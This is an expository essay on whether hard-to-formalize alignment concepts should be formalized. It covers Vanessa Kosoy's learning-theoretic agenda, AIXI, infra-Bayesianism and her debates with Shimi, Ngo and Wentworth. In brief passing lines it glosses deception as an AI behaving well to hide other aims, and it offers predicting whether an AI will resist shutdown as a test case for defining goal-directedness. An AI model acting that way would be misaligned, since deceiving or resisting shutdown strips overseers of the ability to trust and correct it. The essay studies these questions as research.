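# Vanessa Kosoy's argument that hard-to-formalize ideas in AI alignment should still be formalized

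## Deconfusion, formalization and Kosoy's research programme

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Much of its reasoning relies on words such as "agent", "goal" and "value", which don't yet have mathematical definitions that the field as a whole accepts. Some researchers keep trying to define these words mathematically. Others think informal reasoning gets further, at least for now, and that the difficulty of defining the words suggests that it is too early to use mathematics or that mathematics is the wrong tool.

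Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research programme called the learning-theoretic agenda, thinks that when a concept resists mathematical definition, researchers should keep trying to define it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, also wants to use mathematics eventually, but leaves out formal detail until finding the right definitions. Proponents of shard theory, an account of how trained neural networks come to have something like values, mostly reason about those networks informally.

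The argument is debated most actively in agent foundations, the branch of alignment which studies what an agent is in mathematical terms. According to *Deconfusion*, an undated introduction to the branch, its researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, but are still too confused about how to think about the subject to define them.

### One concept at three levels of precision

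Formalization means stating an idea as mathematical definitions and claims precise enough for someone to prove or refute them. Deconfusion is research that aims to make a vague concept clear enough to reason about without talking nonsense. The term "deconfusion" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study catastrophic risks from AI. In conversations about those risks in the late 1990s, some people objected that the economy was already superintelligent, so a superintelligent machine would be nothing new. Answering them required a clearer idea of what "superintelligent" meant, but no theorem. So deconfusion can happen without formalization, at least in easy cases.

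Goal-directedness is a harder case, although it is easy to describe intuitively. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described an agent as a system that has particular goals, learns sophisticated models of the world, and uses those models to make long-term plans for achieving its goals. Most people can apply this description to a chess player or a fox, but it gives little help with a thermostat, a company or a large language model because it leaves open what counts as having a goal and how sophisticated a model has to be.

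A half-precise definition calls a system goal-directed if its behaviour maximizes the expected value of some utility function, a rule that gives every possible course of events a number. This definition excludes nothing, because for any behaviour one can write down a utility function that gives a high score to exactly that behaviour and a low score to everything else. Even a rock counts as goal-directed, since it maximizes a utility function that rewards lying still. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, notes that under such a function the behaviour is optimal whatever the system believes about the world. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued on similar grounds that a system's utility function can't be inferred from its behaviour alone. Kosoy argues that it can be, but agrees that the naive definition fails. This failure was hard to see in the intuitive idea of goal-directedness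 and became obvious once somebody wrote the condition down.

For a fully mathematical version one can turn to the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed. Let a policy π be a complete rule for choosing actions given everything observed so far, and let μ range over all computable environments, meaning all worlds that a computer program could simulate. The score of the policy is

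Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy can expect to collect in environment μ, scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. A policy scores well by collecting reward across many environments, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. The formula is unambiguous once someone has chosen the programming language used to measure program length.

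That last condition is a weakness. In most of the theory of program length, the choice of language hardly matters, because switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed constant. In the Legg-Hutter sum, the constant sits in an exponent, where it can multiply an environment's weight many times over, and Kosoy points out that no theorem of the usual kind limits this effect. She also objects that Legg and Hutter treat reward as one of the things the agent observes, which amounts to choosing its goal in advance. A system that skilfully pursued some other goal and ignored the reward signal could score badly. So the formula is precise but does not quite capture what people mean by goal-directedness. Both sides of the later dispute can use this example. Kosoy can say that the formula exposed two specific defects for the next definition to repair, and a sceptic can say that the idea was formalized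 before anyone knew what the definition should capture.

### AIXI and the learning-theoretic agenda

The policy with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score is AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent that learns and plans optimally on average over all computable environments. AIXI formalizes each part of the intuitive description of an agent. Learning from a state of ignorance becomes Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The preference for simple explanations becomes the Solomonoff prior, a set of starting probabilities that favours worlds with short programs. Planning becomes the choice of actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, even in principle, because its hypotheses include every possible program and no general procedure can identify the ones that never finish running.

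Kosoy starts from AIXI and frames the foundational part of her programme as repairing its faults. One fault is that AIXI is uncomputable. Another is that it does best on average across an enormous collection of possible worlds, which leaves open how well it would do in any particular one. Its utility depends only on what it observes, whereas a person can care about how many people suffer from malaria without ever observing the number. AIXI also measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that predicts the agent's own observations. Physicists instead look for simple laws about particles and fields, and would find it hopeless to write physics as equations for the colour of each point on somebody's retina. Finally, AIXI is a recipe for an ideal agent with a given goal, so it gives no way to tell whether an actual brain or network is an agent, or what it wants.

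After a bachelor's degree in mathematics, Kosoy worked for years in software, mostly on computer vision algorithms. She says she began doing alignment research in her free time after coming across papers by Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. MIRI later paid for some of the work, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which finances projects on catastrophic risk, let her do it full-time. As of 2025 she was research lead at a group called CORAL, director of AI research at the non-profit ALTER, and a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, pursuing the same research in all three positions. The programme was still active in January 2026, when a post linking to her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) invited applications for her mentorship.

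The learning-theoretic agenda aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy wants the theory to cover humans and hypothetical aliens as well as machines, partly because an AI that is to learn human values needs some account of humans as things that have values. Others in the wider field of agent foundations have started from different areas, such as the theory of mathematical proof. Kosoy's programme instead uses learning theory, which studies how much data and computation it takes to learn something, together with control theory and the mathematics of program length. She hopes that a finished theory would let researchers prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least conjecture it on strong grounds. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution but much less sure that the solution would arrive in time, and she said that most of the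 work still lay ahead.

### Does deconfusion require formalization?

A 2021 exchange of comments addressed whether clarifying a concept has to end in mathematics. The comments were on a post of 30 August, Adam Shimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), which divided the field in two. Conceptual research means clarifying ideas such as deception and power-seeking and looking for ways to deal with the problems this reveals. Applied research means testing those ideas by experiment and adapting existing fields to alignment. Shimi thought the field needed both, and worried that the conceptual half had fallen far behind in people and prestige.

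An older MIRI post had suggested that alignment should follow the same path as research on causality, which began as philosophy, became mathematics through Judea Pearl's work, and then became engineering. Shimi replied that most of the field had given up hope of formalizing all of philosophy and then building the result, and that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". He had warned at greater length shortly before, in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021).

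Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that nobody had proposed formalizing all of philosophy. He wrote that Pearl's work on causality was itself a case of deconfusion, and that MIRI's mathematical research had always had the same purpose. When its researchers tried to sketch how one might align an AI, they immediately ran into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals, which they wanted to resolve. Bensinger argued by analogy that people who are confused about whether a machine could compute chess moves at all are poorly placed to design a good chess program. Shimi conceded the hyperbole but maintained that MIRI's example had led newcomers, Shimi among them, to believe that they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute anything, when most of the field's big insights had come from less formal thinking. Even Pearl's mathematics might not be final, because Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had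 since questioned some of its assumptions.

Another commenter argued that deconfusion and formalization may be different activities, but someone who has truly stopped being confused about a concept should need little further effort to formalize it. On this view, if you think you have deconfused a concept but still can't formalize it, that is a warning sign that you may be as confused as before. The commenter gave three examples of clarification that had ended in mathematics: Alex Turner's work on power-seeking, Wentworth's on abstraction, and Garrabrant's on the boundary between an agent and its environment.

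Shimi replied that people clarify a concept for some use, which determines how clear it has to be. Putting a concept into a program requires formalizing it, but many other uses do not. Of the examples, he counted only the work on abstraction as a complete clarification of its concept. Turner's definition looked promising, but nobody could yet apply it unambiguously to all the subgoals it ought to cover. He thought the value in each case came from going back and forth between the mathematics and the odd informal intuitions behind it. He also listed ideas that had already proved useful without being formalized, among them deception (an AI behaving well to hide other aims), myopia (an AI caring only about the immediate results of its actions) and the orthogonality thesis (the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal).

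The commenter agreed with much of this, accepting that some formalizations miss the essence of the concept and some serve no purpose. But the commenter argued that a complete clarification will admit a natural formalization almost by definition, and that trying to write one down is a worthwhile check on one's own understanding, even if nobody ever uses the result. On this view, a productive line of research will yield many definitions that look premature from outside. Shimi called this an excellent summary and agreed with nearly all of it, including the claim that anyone who has totally deconfused a concept should be able to write it down as a model or program. He added only that the field, at its current stage, makes plenty of use of concepts that are not yet totally deconfused.

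Kosoy and Shimi agreed that complete deconfusion makes formalization possible. This does not imply that a formalized concept is clear, as the Legg-Hutter measure shows, or that a concept nobody can formalize is useless, which was Shimi's point about deception and myopia. Failure to formalize a concept is a warning sign, but its strength depends on how serious the attempt was. Failure after an afternoon's work shows very little, and failure after years might mean that the concept is muddled or that the mathematics it needs does not exist yet. The comments did not settle how to tell these two explanations apart.

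### Formalization as goal, test and method

Arguments like this one tend to conflate three claims. The first is that formalization is the goal, so research on a concept is unfinished until it yields mathematical definitions. The second is that formalization is a test, because trying to write a concept down mathematically shows whether anybody understands it. The third and most demanding is that formalization is the method, so researchers should work with explicit mathematics from early on and improve it as they go. A person can hold any of these without the others. Shimi accepted formalization as a test, at least for claims of complete understanding, but denied that every useful concept has to be formalized. Wentworth agrees that formalization is the goal but has doubts about using it as the method.

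Kosoy's statements support all three, though not equally well. She stated the goal explicitly. After giving Petillo the informal description of an agent, she said that the whole point of the programme was to turn that description into a completely formal definition and then study what follows from it.

The evidence that Kosoy treats formalization as a test comes from her own experience with the orthogonality thesis, one of the ideas on Shimi's list of informal successes. She told Petillo that the thesis seems obvious in hindsight, but that she had needed to see it in terms of mathematical objects before it convinced her, with values as a utility function and an agent as an optimal policy for that function. Until then, she couldn't tell whether the argument was more than philosophical hand-waving. The mathematics confirmed an idea that other people had found persuasive without it. The anecdote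 shows that success at formalizing an idea can raise her confidence in it, but not that she shares the commenter's harsher view that failure should lower it.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* advises researchers to "start with plausible assumptions and try to build a theory". The assumptions gain support if the theory is rich, connects with other bodies of knowledge, explains things or proves useful in practice. If no theory results, the researchers have probably still learned something. Kosoy wrote this in defence of the assumption that an ideal agent maximizes expected utility. Critics often object that real people have no utility function. She replies that a productive critic would offer a demonstrably better alternative, or a very concrete problem that nobody can solve without one, and that until then the best strategy is to continue with the assumption. She treated AIXI similarly, adopting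 a model with known faults and making those faults the research agenda. Her method still begins with an intuitive picture of an agent, without which she could not say that AIXI has faults.

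## Kosoy's case for formalizing what is hard to formalize

Kosoy has to show both that alignment needs a mathematical theory of agents and that such a theory is possible, since needing a theory doesn't guarantee that one can exist.

### Why alignment would need a theory

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives three reasons for wanting a theory. One is that researchers with a proof of alignment, or a well-supported conjecture, would have to trust only its assumptions, which anyone can read. By contrast, any step in an informal safety argument may be wrong or hide an assumption nobody has noticed. Kosoy told Petillo that debates about whether a design is safe currently come down to hand-waving philosophical arguments. She doesn't think a proof would be enough on its own. A provably secure login protocol doesn't protect someone whose password is their birthday, and somebody would likewise have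 to check that the proof's assumptions hold for the actual machine, which might take physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

The definition of "aligned" also needs checking, because a proof based on it won't reveal whether it leaves something out. Kosoy proposes calling an AI aligned when it approximately maximizes the expected value of the user's utility function, with the expectation taken over the user's own beliefs. The AI can still come to know more than the user, as most people would want, because it can start from the user's beliefs and then gather more evidence. The starting beliefs matter because an AI with the right goals but very different starting beliefs might come to accept a hypothesis that the user would have rejected, such as a particular theory about living in a simulation, and act on it disastrously. Somebody who thinks of alignment as "having the right goals"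 could easily miss this.

Kosoy also argues that data alone can't show that a system will stay safe when it is larger, works in a new setting or runs on a different algorithm. A trend can hold for a while and then break at a phase transition, an abrupt change like the freezing of water. People who merely extend the trend line get no warning, and updating it afterwards is too late if the break was a catastrophe. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), starts from a similar worry, that a model can do well in training and act unsafely elsewhere. Kosoy adds that algorithms are mathematical objects, so researchers can study them without waiting for data, whereas physicists often have to wait. She wants experiments as well, but thinks theory has fallen behind in alignment.

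This is a good argument for having some theory of how AI systems generalize, but a weaker one for Kosoy's own theory, because she says nobody has a good theory of why deep learning works. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can efficiently learn arbitrary data, yet neural networks succeed with text, audio and images. So the world presumably has some general property that makes it learnable, perhaps that it consists of separable parts, but nobody has described that property mathematically. Kosoy hopes a theory of deep learning will eventually connect with her theory of agents. If it doesn't, people might build new algorithms that they understand, or reason by analogy from simpler ones. Deep Q-learning, for example, adapts an older method that has mathematical guarantees.

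Theory can help even people who never calculate anything with it. Someone who understands heat, work and entropy can reason about engines much more easily, even informally. People built engines before thermodynamics existed, which slightly weakens the example. Kosoy pointed this out herself in 2018, and answered that trial and error works poorly when failures are too rare for testers to notice but do great damage when they happen.

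These reasons don't explain why researchers should keep trying to formalize the concepts that resist definition, rather than formalize the easy parts and leave the rest. Kosoy replies that if a future AI lacks some aspect of intelligent agency that nobody understands, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If the AI has that aspect and nobody knows how or why, it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and an unexplained phenomenon is likely to make its designers miss. The argument depends heavily on these two judgments of probability. Engineers build reliable things out of materials they only partly understand, and Kosoy doesn't show that partial understanding would fail here.

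Kosoy would rather avoid one hard concept, corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. She doesn't find it an especially natural concept, so she expects it to be especially hard to formalize and therefore hard to implement, and she is fairly pessimistic about approaches that depend on it. For her, the difficulty of formalizing a concept can be a reason to leave it out of the design, but it doesn't justify building on the concept informally.

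### When to complicate a model

Kosoy advises researchers to start from plausible assumptions and judge the theory by its results. They should begin with the simplest model and go beyond it only once they understand it well and can see clearly that it is inadequate. Even if a person consists of several competing sub-agents, or wants different things at different times, Kosoy would model the person as a single agent first, partly because sub-agents that cooperate well enough behave like one agent. She doubts that philosophical argument alone can settle whether the simpler model is adequate. Researchers have found useful departures from ordinary expected utility, such as quantilization, in which an AI picks at random among its better options instead of always taking the best. According to Kosoy, these came from work on concrete problems, not from objections to the axioms.

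In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Shimi describes how this way of working can go wrong. People with a mathematical background, himself included, often believe without noticing that only the formalization matters. They then prefer an inaccurate formalization to the better informal idea behind it, and forget the informal idea. Kosoy's rule gives some protection, as long as somebody remembers what the simple model was supposed to capture. But understanding a simple model well can take years, and until then the rule gives no reason to replace it.

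### The exchange with Richard Ngo

In 2018 Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, published an essay called "Realism about rationality", which questioned whether intelligence has a simple theory. Ngo contrasted momentum, which physicists can define with an equation, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but nobody can give a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness.

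Kosoy replied in the comments that biologists can define fitness, as the expected number of descendants, and that they study evolution with mathematical models. These models describe which evolutionary dynamics are possible rather than any particular animal. She made the same distinction about minds. The human brain is messy because evolution fitted it to particular hardware and a particular environment, with many accidents along the way. A theory of agents would describe the whole space of possible minds, and it could be simple even if every actual mind is complicated. Similarly, people expect the physics of which continents a planet can have to be fairly simple, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa.

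She also argued that a theory of rationality *should* be simple, because people expect fundamental physics to be simple and rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics. People use it to work out which physical theory to believe. Ngo was unconvinced but found it hard to say why. As an analogy, he said that mathematics allows people to analyse tic-tac-toe, although it is much more complex than the game. Another reader of the exchange objected more directly that rationality may be basic in the sense that people need it to discover physics, but that this doesn't give it a simple core. This objection seems right, because Kosoy's argument concerns the order in which people come to know things, and a tool can be more complicated than what people discover with it.

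Another commenter doubted that good algorithms are simple, because the fastest known methods of multiplying matrices were far more complicated than the schoolbook method and had become more so with each improvement. Kosoy thought it likely that either there is a best achievable speed, with a proof of optimality that people can understand, or faster methods grow more complicated without limit, and people can prove that. Either way there would be a theory, and she expected the same of intelligence. The commenter answered that machine learning can produce a program that works well but is too long for anyone to prove much about, and that human intelligence may be similar. Kosoy thought deep learning was mysterious because the field was young. Five years later, when she spoke to Petillo, there was still no good theory of why deep learning works, which slightly supports the commenter's view.

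Ngo argued from the difficulty of formalizing human reasoning, most of which he wrote is unlike mathematics. People link vague concepts and recognise useful patterns, and nobody is close to formalizing how they do it. Kosoy thought this confused an object with a representation of the object. Mathematicians can understand a learning algorithm perfectly even though nothing inside the running algorithm describes the mathematics they use. Ngo agreed, but maintained that having no idea how to formalize the main component of human reasoning is "some evidence against the possibility of formalisation". Kosoy's point doesn't answer this, because Ngo was talking about the failure of researchers who study reasoning, and they can use methods other than introspection.

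### The cryptography analogy

Ngo also doubted that an abstract theory of intelligence would be useful. He argued that the theory of evolution can explain how sexual reproduction helps a species adapt faster, but it doesn't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy strongly disagreed. She thought birds were a confusing example because improving a bird means modifying a messy system that already exists. Mechanics, chemistry and thermodynamics greatly help people build a car from scratch, and a spaceship is far more complex than a car but needs no less theory.

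Her main example was cryptography. People have encrypted messages since ancient times, but in the 1930s there was almost no theory of encryption. Even in the 1960s the existing theory, Claude Shannon's, ignored how much computation an attacker would need. A sceptic at the time could have called encryption an obviously messy domain where theory was nearly useless. Today theory is essential to the field. Cryptographers still can't prove most of their systems secure outright, but they can show that the security of many protocols follows from a small number of connected conjectures. Kosoy hopes for the same in AI safety, which she considers a similar problem, except that the threat comes from perverse incentives and subagents inside the AI instead of an outside attacker.

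A cryptographer can specify what an attacker sees, how much computing power the attacker has and what counts as breaking the code. Alignment researchers can't yet do the equivalent. Kosoy could reply that cryptographers didn't always have those definitions either, and that finding them was much of the achievement. It is harder to answer the objection that people can attack a real cipher and learn from its failure, whereas the failures that worry Kosoy most would leave nobody around to learn from them.

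She also chose cryptography knowing that it had eventually been formalized. How much a long failure to formalize something proves depends on how often such failures end in success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept with a good mathematical definition has a 90% chance of remaining unformalized after ten years' work, while a concept without one is certain to. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a good definition exists should then lower that estimate to about 47%. If only 30% of definable concepts remained unformalized that long, the estimate should drop to 23%. Cryptography suggests that the wait can be very long, but a fair count would include fields that looked just as unpromising and stayed that way. Neither Kosoy nor Ngo attempted such a count. Ngo claimed only "some evidence", which is compatible with everything Kosoy said about cryptography. She granted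 that she couldn't prove an abstract theory of intelligence possible without creating it, and added that the same is true of any endeavour.

### Guessing a password

An example from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows what one can learn from a failed attempt at formalization. It concerns regret bounds, which are guaranteed limits on how much reward a learning agent loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start.

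No agent can have such a guarantee in every environment. Suppose that in one world pressing button A gives permanent reward and pressing button B means no reward ever, and that in another world the buttons are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has to choose a button, and if it chooses wrong, it can never recover. Kosoy therefore sets irreversible traps aside and asks what guarantee is possible without them.

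A natural guess is that agents can learn simple worlds quickly. Let K again be the environment's description length in bits. Let D be the longest time that a well-informed agent would need, on average, to get from one situation to another, and let T be the number of steps for which the agent acts. One might hope for a bound of the form

regret ≤ C · K^α · D^β · T^γ, with γ < 1

where C, α, β and γ are fixed numbers. Since γ is less than 1, the average loss per step would shrink towards zero over time.

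Now suppose the agent is at a terminal that requires a password of n binary digits. The agent types one digit per step. If all n digits are right, the terminal unlocks and gives one unit of reward per step for as long as the agent stays logged in. If any digit is wrong, the agent has to start again, with no hint about which digits were wrong.

If n = 20, the environment takes about 20 bits to describe, plus a fixed number of bits for the rules, which are the same for every password. D is less than 40 steps, enough to finish a wrong entry and then type the right one. The environment is tiny by both measures, but there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible passwords. An agent that tries them one after another needs about half a million tries on average, or about ten million keystrokes. No strategy does better, because a failed try rules out only one password.

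The bound fails, for example, when α, β and γ are 1/2, C is 1, and the agent acts for 2^20 steps. The bound then allows a loss of about 29,000 units, but the agent has time to test only a twentieth of the passwords, so its average loss is about a million. A larger C would cover this case, but with 40 digits and 2^40 steps the loss is about 18,000 times what the bound allows, and the ratio grows with n. The bound also fails for other fixed exponents as long as γ is below 1.

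Passwords are obviously hard to guess, but it was less obvious that this would ruin the natural theorem about simple worlds, or why. The theorem fails because K does not distinguish the rules of the game, which have a structure that an agent can learn, from the password, which is random and can only be found by brute force. Kosoy proposes separating them with a quantity called sophistication, which measures roughly how much of an object's shortest description is structure and how much is noise. A corrected bound would treat the 20 random bits differently from the rules. She hopes for such a theorem but has not proved one. She later learned that Ronca and De Giacomo had dealt with the same obstacle in a related setting by assuming that an agent acting at random is likely to reach every state. Kosoy considers this assumption too restrictive. It excludes the password game, for instance, where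 random typing succeeds about once in a million tries.

### A conjecture that a reader refuted

Kosoy's attempt to define goal-directedness led to a claim that turned out to be false. Her proposed measure of agency penalizes the contrived utility functions that defeated the naive definition. The measure credits a policy for how well it maximizes some utility function, given some starting beliefs, and subtracts the number of bits needed to describe that function and those beliefs. A utility function made to reward one behaviour has to contain a description of that behaviour, so the penalty cancels the credit. The score can't exceed the length of the shortest program for the policy, so a rock scores almost nothing.

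To reveal what an agent wants, this measure should give a more or less unique answer. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal, in AIXI's sense, for two utility functions, then the functions are locally equivalent. This means that for histories close to any given one, you can get one function from the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

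A reader, Frank_R, asked whether one could slightly alter a utility function in places that the best policy never visits. A Go program would still play the same winning strategy if some weird board position were worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was obviously false, because setting a utility function to zero after an action that the best policy never takes leaves that policy the best. She suggested four possible repairs, including letting utility depend only on what the agent observes.

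Another reader then found a counterexample to that repair. Suppose the agent sees one of two symbols at each step, and let k be the length of the initial run of the first symbol. One utility function equals 1 − 2^(−k) and the other equals 1 − 3^(−k). Both increase with k, so the same policy can be best for both. But converting one function into the other near an endless run would require a multiplier of (3/2)^k, which changes with k. The reader noted that the policy in this example is very simple, so the question remained open for policies with extremely high agency scores, the case that interested Kosoy most.

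Frank_R also claimed to have found a computable utility function that wasn't continuous. Kosoy showed that the function wasn't computable, and Frank_R accepted this. Each of these disputes ended within a few comments, with one side conceding. Kosoy's exchange with Ngo was longer, and they still disagreed at the end about whether a theory of intelligence would be useful.

Making the measure precise did not settle whether it captures agency. One reader worried that some very capable agents have short programs and would therefore get low scores. Kosoy said she was well aware of this and expected the current version to be only a toy model, to be replaced by a better one that accounts for computing time. The reader could see the problem only by comparing the score with an informal idea of agency.

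### What the programme has produced

Many of the programme's results concern infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's approach to worlds too complicated for the agent to model exactly. An ordinary Bayesian agent assumes that one of its hypotheses describes the world correctly and completely. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete, giving a set of probability distributions without specifying which is right. For example, the agent can believe that every second digit in a sequence is zero and assume nothing about the others. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case within the set. Kosoy and her collaborators have found a consistent rule for updating such beliefs, equivalent to one that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described. They have also shown how to represent environments in which someone predicts what the agent will do.

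Later work includes Kosoy's master's thesis, which analyzes regret in a simple class of infra-Bayesian problems, and a 2025 paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, whose first author writes under the name Diffractor. The paper extends an existing theory of how quickly agents can learn by acting, so that it covers models that give each decision a set of probability distributions. Kosoy describes the existing theory as nearly universal for one standard form of reinforcement learning, so extending it is progress on guarantees for agents with incomplete models, though still far from a proof that any particular AI is aligned. After these regret bounds were worked out, Kosoy described the search for a prior that is rich enough for the real world but practical to compute with as "still very much open".

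David Matolcsi's *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) assessed how much progress the theory had made on some of the agenda's problems. Matolcsi also criticized infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension that drops AIXI's assumption that the agent has a privileged place in the universe. Kosoy's own alignment proposal depends on this extension, but she has acknowledged that it applies only to agents whose values obey a constraint called the monotonicity principle, which she calls bizarre. Under this constraint, an AI would give no weight to a user's wish that certain computations never run, such as a detailed simulation of a person in pain. This is close to the danger Shimi described, since the mathematics restricts what an agent may value. But Kosoy did not come to accept the restriction. She called it by far the biggest issue with the framework and has since posted a proposed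 solution.

She also says that the programme has more open problems ready to work on than competent researchers. In 2023 she expected multiple decades to pass before AI could threaten human survival. If there is much less time than that, the programme needs far more labour than it has. One forum reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggested that automated researchers might provide it, and that solving the problems Kosoy has stated might be one of their main tasks. The reviewer wrote that many people talk about automating alignment research, and asked who is thinking hard about what the automated researchers should do. Another commenter liked the agenda but thought that safety work based on AIXI was overrated compared with other agendas that rely on automated research.

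*Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives a reason to expect precise statements to matter more as AI improves. Informal expert review won't keep up with increasingly superhuman arguments. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but people must still confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. This is often manageable in established mathematics, but in alignment it means deciding whether a definition of "agent" or "aligned" is right, which is the hardest part of Kosoy's programme. An automated researcher could probably have found the flaw in her conjecture about utility functions quickly. But it would need to know what the agency score was for to notice that the score undervalues agents with short programs.

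## Wentworth's case for waiting for the right definitions

Wentworth also wants a mathematical theory of agents and proves theorems towards one. He disagrees with Kosoy about when to make a line of research precise and how much precision to add at each stage. He prefers to leave an argument as a sketch until he has definitions he expects to keep.

Wentworth's reason for wanting theory is close to Kosoy's. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), one of his yearly accounts of his research, he argues that engineering works well mostly in fields whose theoretical foundations people already understand. Trial and error alone rarely gets far, because there are too many things to try without a theory to narrow the search.

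### Natural abstractions and the 2023 critique

Most of Wentworth's work is about natural abstractions, his term for summaries of a system that many different minds would converge on using. One of his examples is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so even a superintelligent observer soon loses track of individual molecules. The total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box don't change, and after a short time these three numbers are all that can help any observer, whether human, alien or machine, predict the gas. If the things people value are natural abstractions too, an AI will probably have concepts for them, and researchers could look for those concepts inside it.

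In 2023 Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan published a long critique of this programme, after checking with Wentworth that they had understood it. He had stated most of his definitions and theorems informally, so readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a proved result. Lang and Chan each wrote out a formal proof of one of the theorems. The critics also objected that nobody had yet run a major experiment, and that the theorems focused on infinite limits, although people and machines use abstractions for finite systems.

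Wentworth agreed with several of these points but defended the informality. His rule is to "only add formality when it's the right formality". He already believed the final theory would have to handle finite systems and approximations, but he didn't yet know the best way to do that. So he sketched his proofs at roughly the level of precision he expected to survive in the final version. More precision would have meant adding assumptions just to complete the proofs.

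He also distinguished seeking the truth from making one's work defensible. Academics have an incentive to turn a sketch into a full proof even if the added assumptions fit reality poorly, because a full proof is harder to attack. Wentworth wanted to find the right pieces quickly and leave defensible proofs until he had them all. He tried to make clear what he thought he understood, so that others could help, but saw little point in making mistakes easy to find where he already doubted the formalism.

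This only works if the author knows which parts of the sketch are doubtful. Wentworth admitted that for a while he had assumed, from his intuitions about physics, that the constraints in his theorems would amount to a few numbers, as they do in a gas. In hindsight he thought this was arguably false in general. A fibre-optic cable, for instance, can carry all the numbers that make up a film across an ocean unchanged. Trying to prove the assumption would probably have exposed the problem sooner.

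### Ad hoc definitions

Shimi's mathematical definition of goal-directedness illustrates Wentworth's worry about premature precision. Shimi based the definition on statistics of a system's behaviour, and Wentworth pointed out that it was ad hoc, meaning that Shimi had adopted it for convenience, without good grounds for thinking it captured the concept. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Shimi accepts the criticism. He had been so relieved to be doing mathematics again that he didn't check the formula carefully against the idea. He also came to think he had been wrong to argue, in an earlier post, that he didn't need to look at what people would use the concept for.

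The discussion with Shimi prompted Wentworth (johnswentworth) to write about the general problem in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?* He imagines someone in the early twentieth century who wants to measure how much information one quantity carries about another, such as a noisy thermometer reading about an engine's temperature. In this scenario, Karl Pearson suggests the square of his correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

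This has some sensible properties, but it can fail badly. Suppose X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and Y = X². Anyone who knows X also knows Y, yet their correlation is zero because the cases of −1 and 1 cancel out. Mutual information, the measure that Claude Shannon later introduced, is 0.92 bits, which is all the information in Y. Someone who had spent years proving theorems about squared correlation would have learned mainly about linear relationships and rather little about information.

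To avoid this, Wentworth looks for intuitive arguments that determine a definition, as equations can determine a solution. If many different formulas satisfy the arguments, there is little reason to expect that the chosen one matches the concept. Shannon's measure of uncertainty meets this standard, since he proved that only one formula, apart from the choice of unit, satisfies three fairly intuitive requirements. When a reader asked why there should be only one right answer, Wentworth replied that the solutions to equations can also form a line or a sphere, which suggests that good arguments might sometimes lead to a family of definitions.

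A definition can be rigorous but still ad hoc, or lack rigor without being ad hoc. Newton and Leibniz based calculus on infinitesimals, infinitely small quantities that one reader called ad hoc because they had no secure foundation. Wentworth thought infinitesimals were less ad hoc, at least at first, than the rigorous limits that replaced them, because they matched people's intuitions better. Kosoy could also use this example, because Newton and Leibniz calculated with an explicit formalism that had known faults, and later mathematicians repaired it.

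Wentworth is also wary of definitions in ordinary prose. In *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*, he advises people who aren't doing mathematics to drop their definitions and give a few examples instead, especially if they think the definitions make them rigorous. Once they are ready to do mathematics, they need definitions, and they often have to do some conceptual work first to find out which ones to use.

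### Triangulating a concept

For that conceptual work, Wentworth recommends starting with one application, asking what it requires, and formalizing the concept for that purpose only. The researcher then does the same for other applications and tries to unify the results. In a comment on Shimi's essay, he said he wouldn't generally expect a good result from fewer than three use cases, and compared the process to triangulating a point on a map. He picks cases that feel as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon.

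For goal-directedness, the cases might be predicting whether an AI will resist being switched off, inferring what a person wants from how they act, and deciding whether a company has aims of its own. A definition that fits only the first case might measure only persistence, which a thermostat has. Persistence is not enough if the definition must also help us work out a person's wishes from clumsy and inconsistent behaviour.

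Not all of the other advice Shimi passes on favours waiting. Garrabrant told him to refuse to formalize the ideas for some time and to keep them vague until they crystallize. But Shimi also recommends building several toy models that contradict one another, so that nobody can settle on one without further thought. He also suggests imagining that a definition has failed and looking for where it went wrong. Both methods require writing mathematics down early, as Kosoy does. The main precaution is to avoid getting attached to that mathematics.

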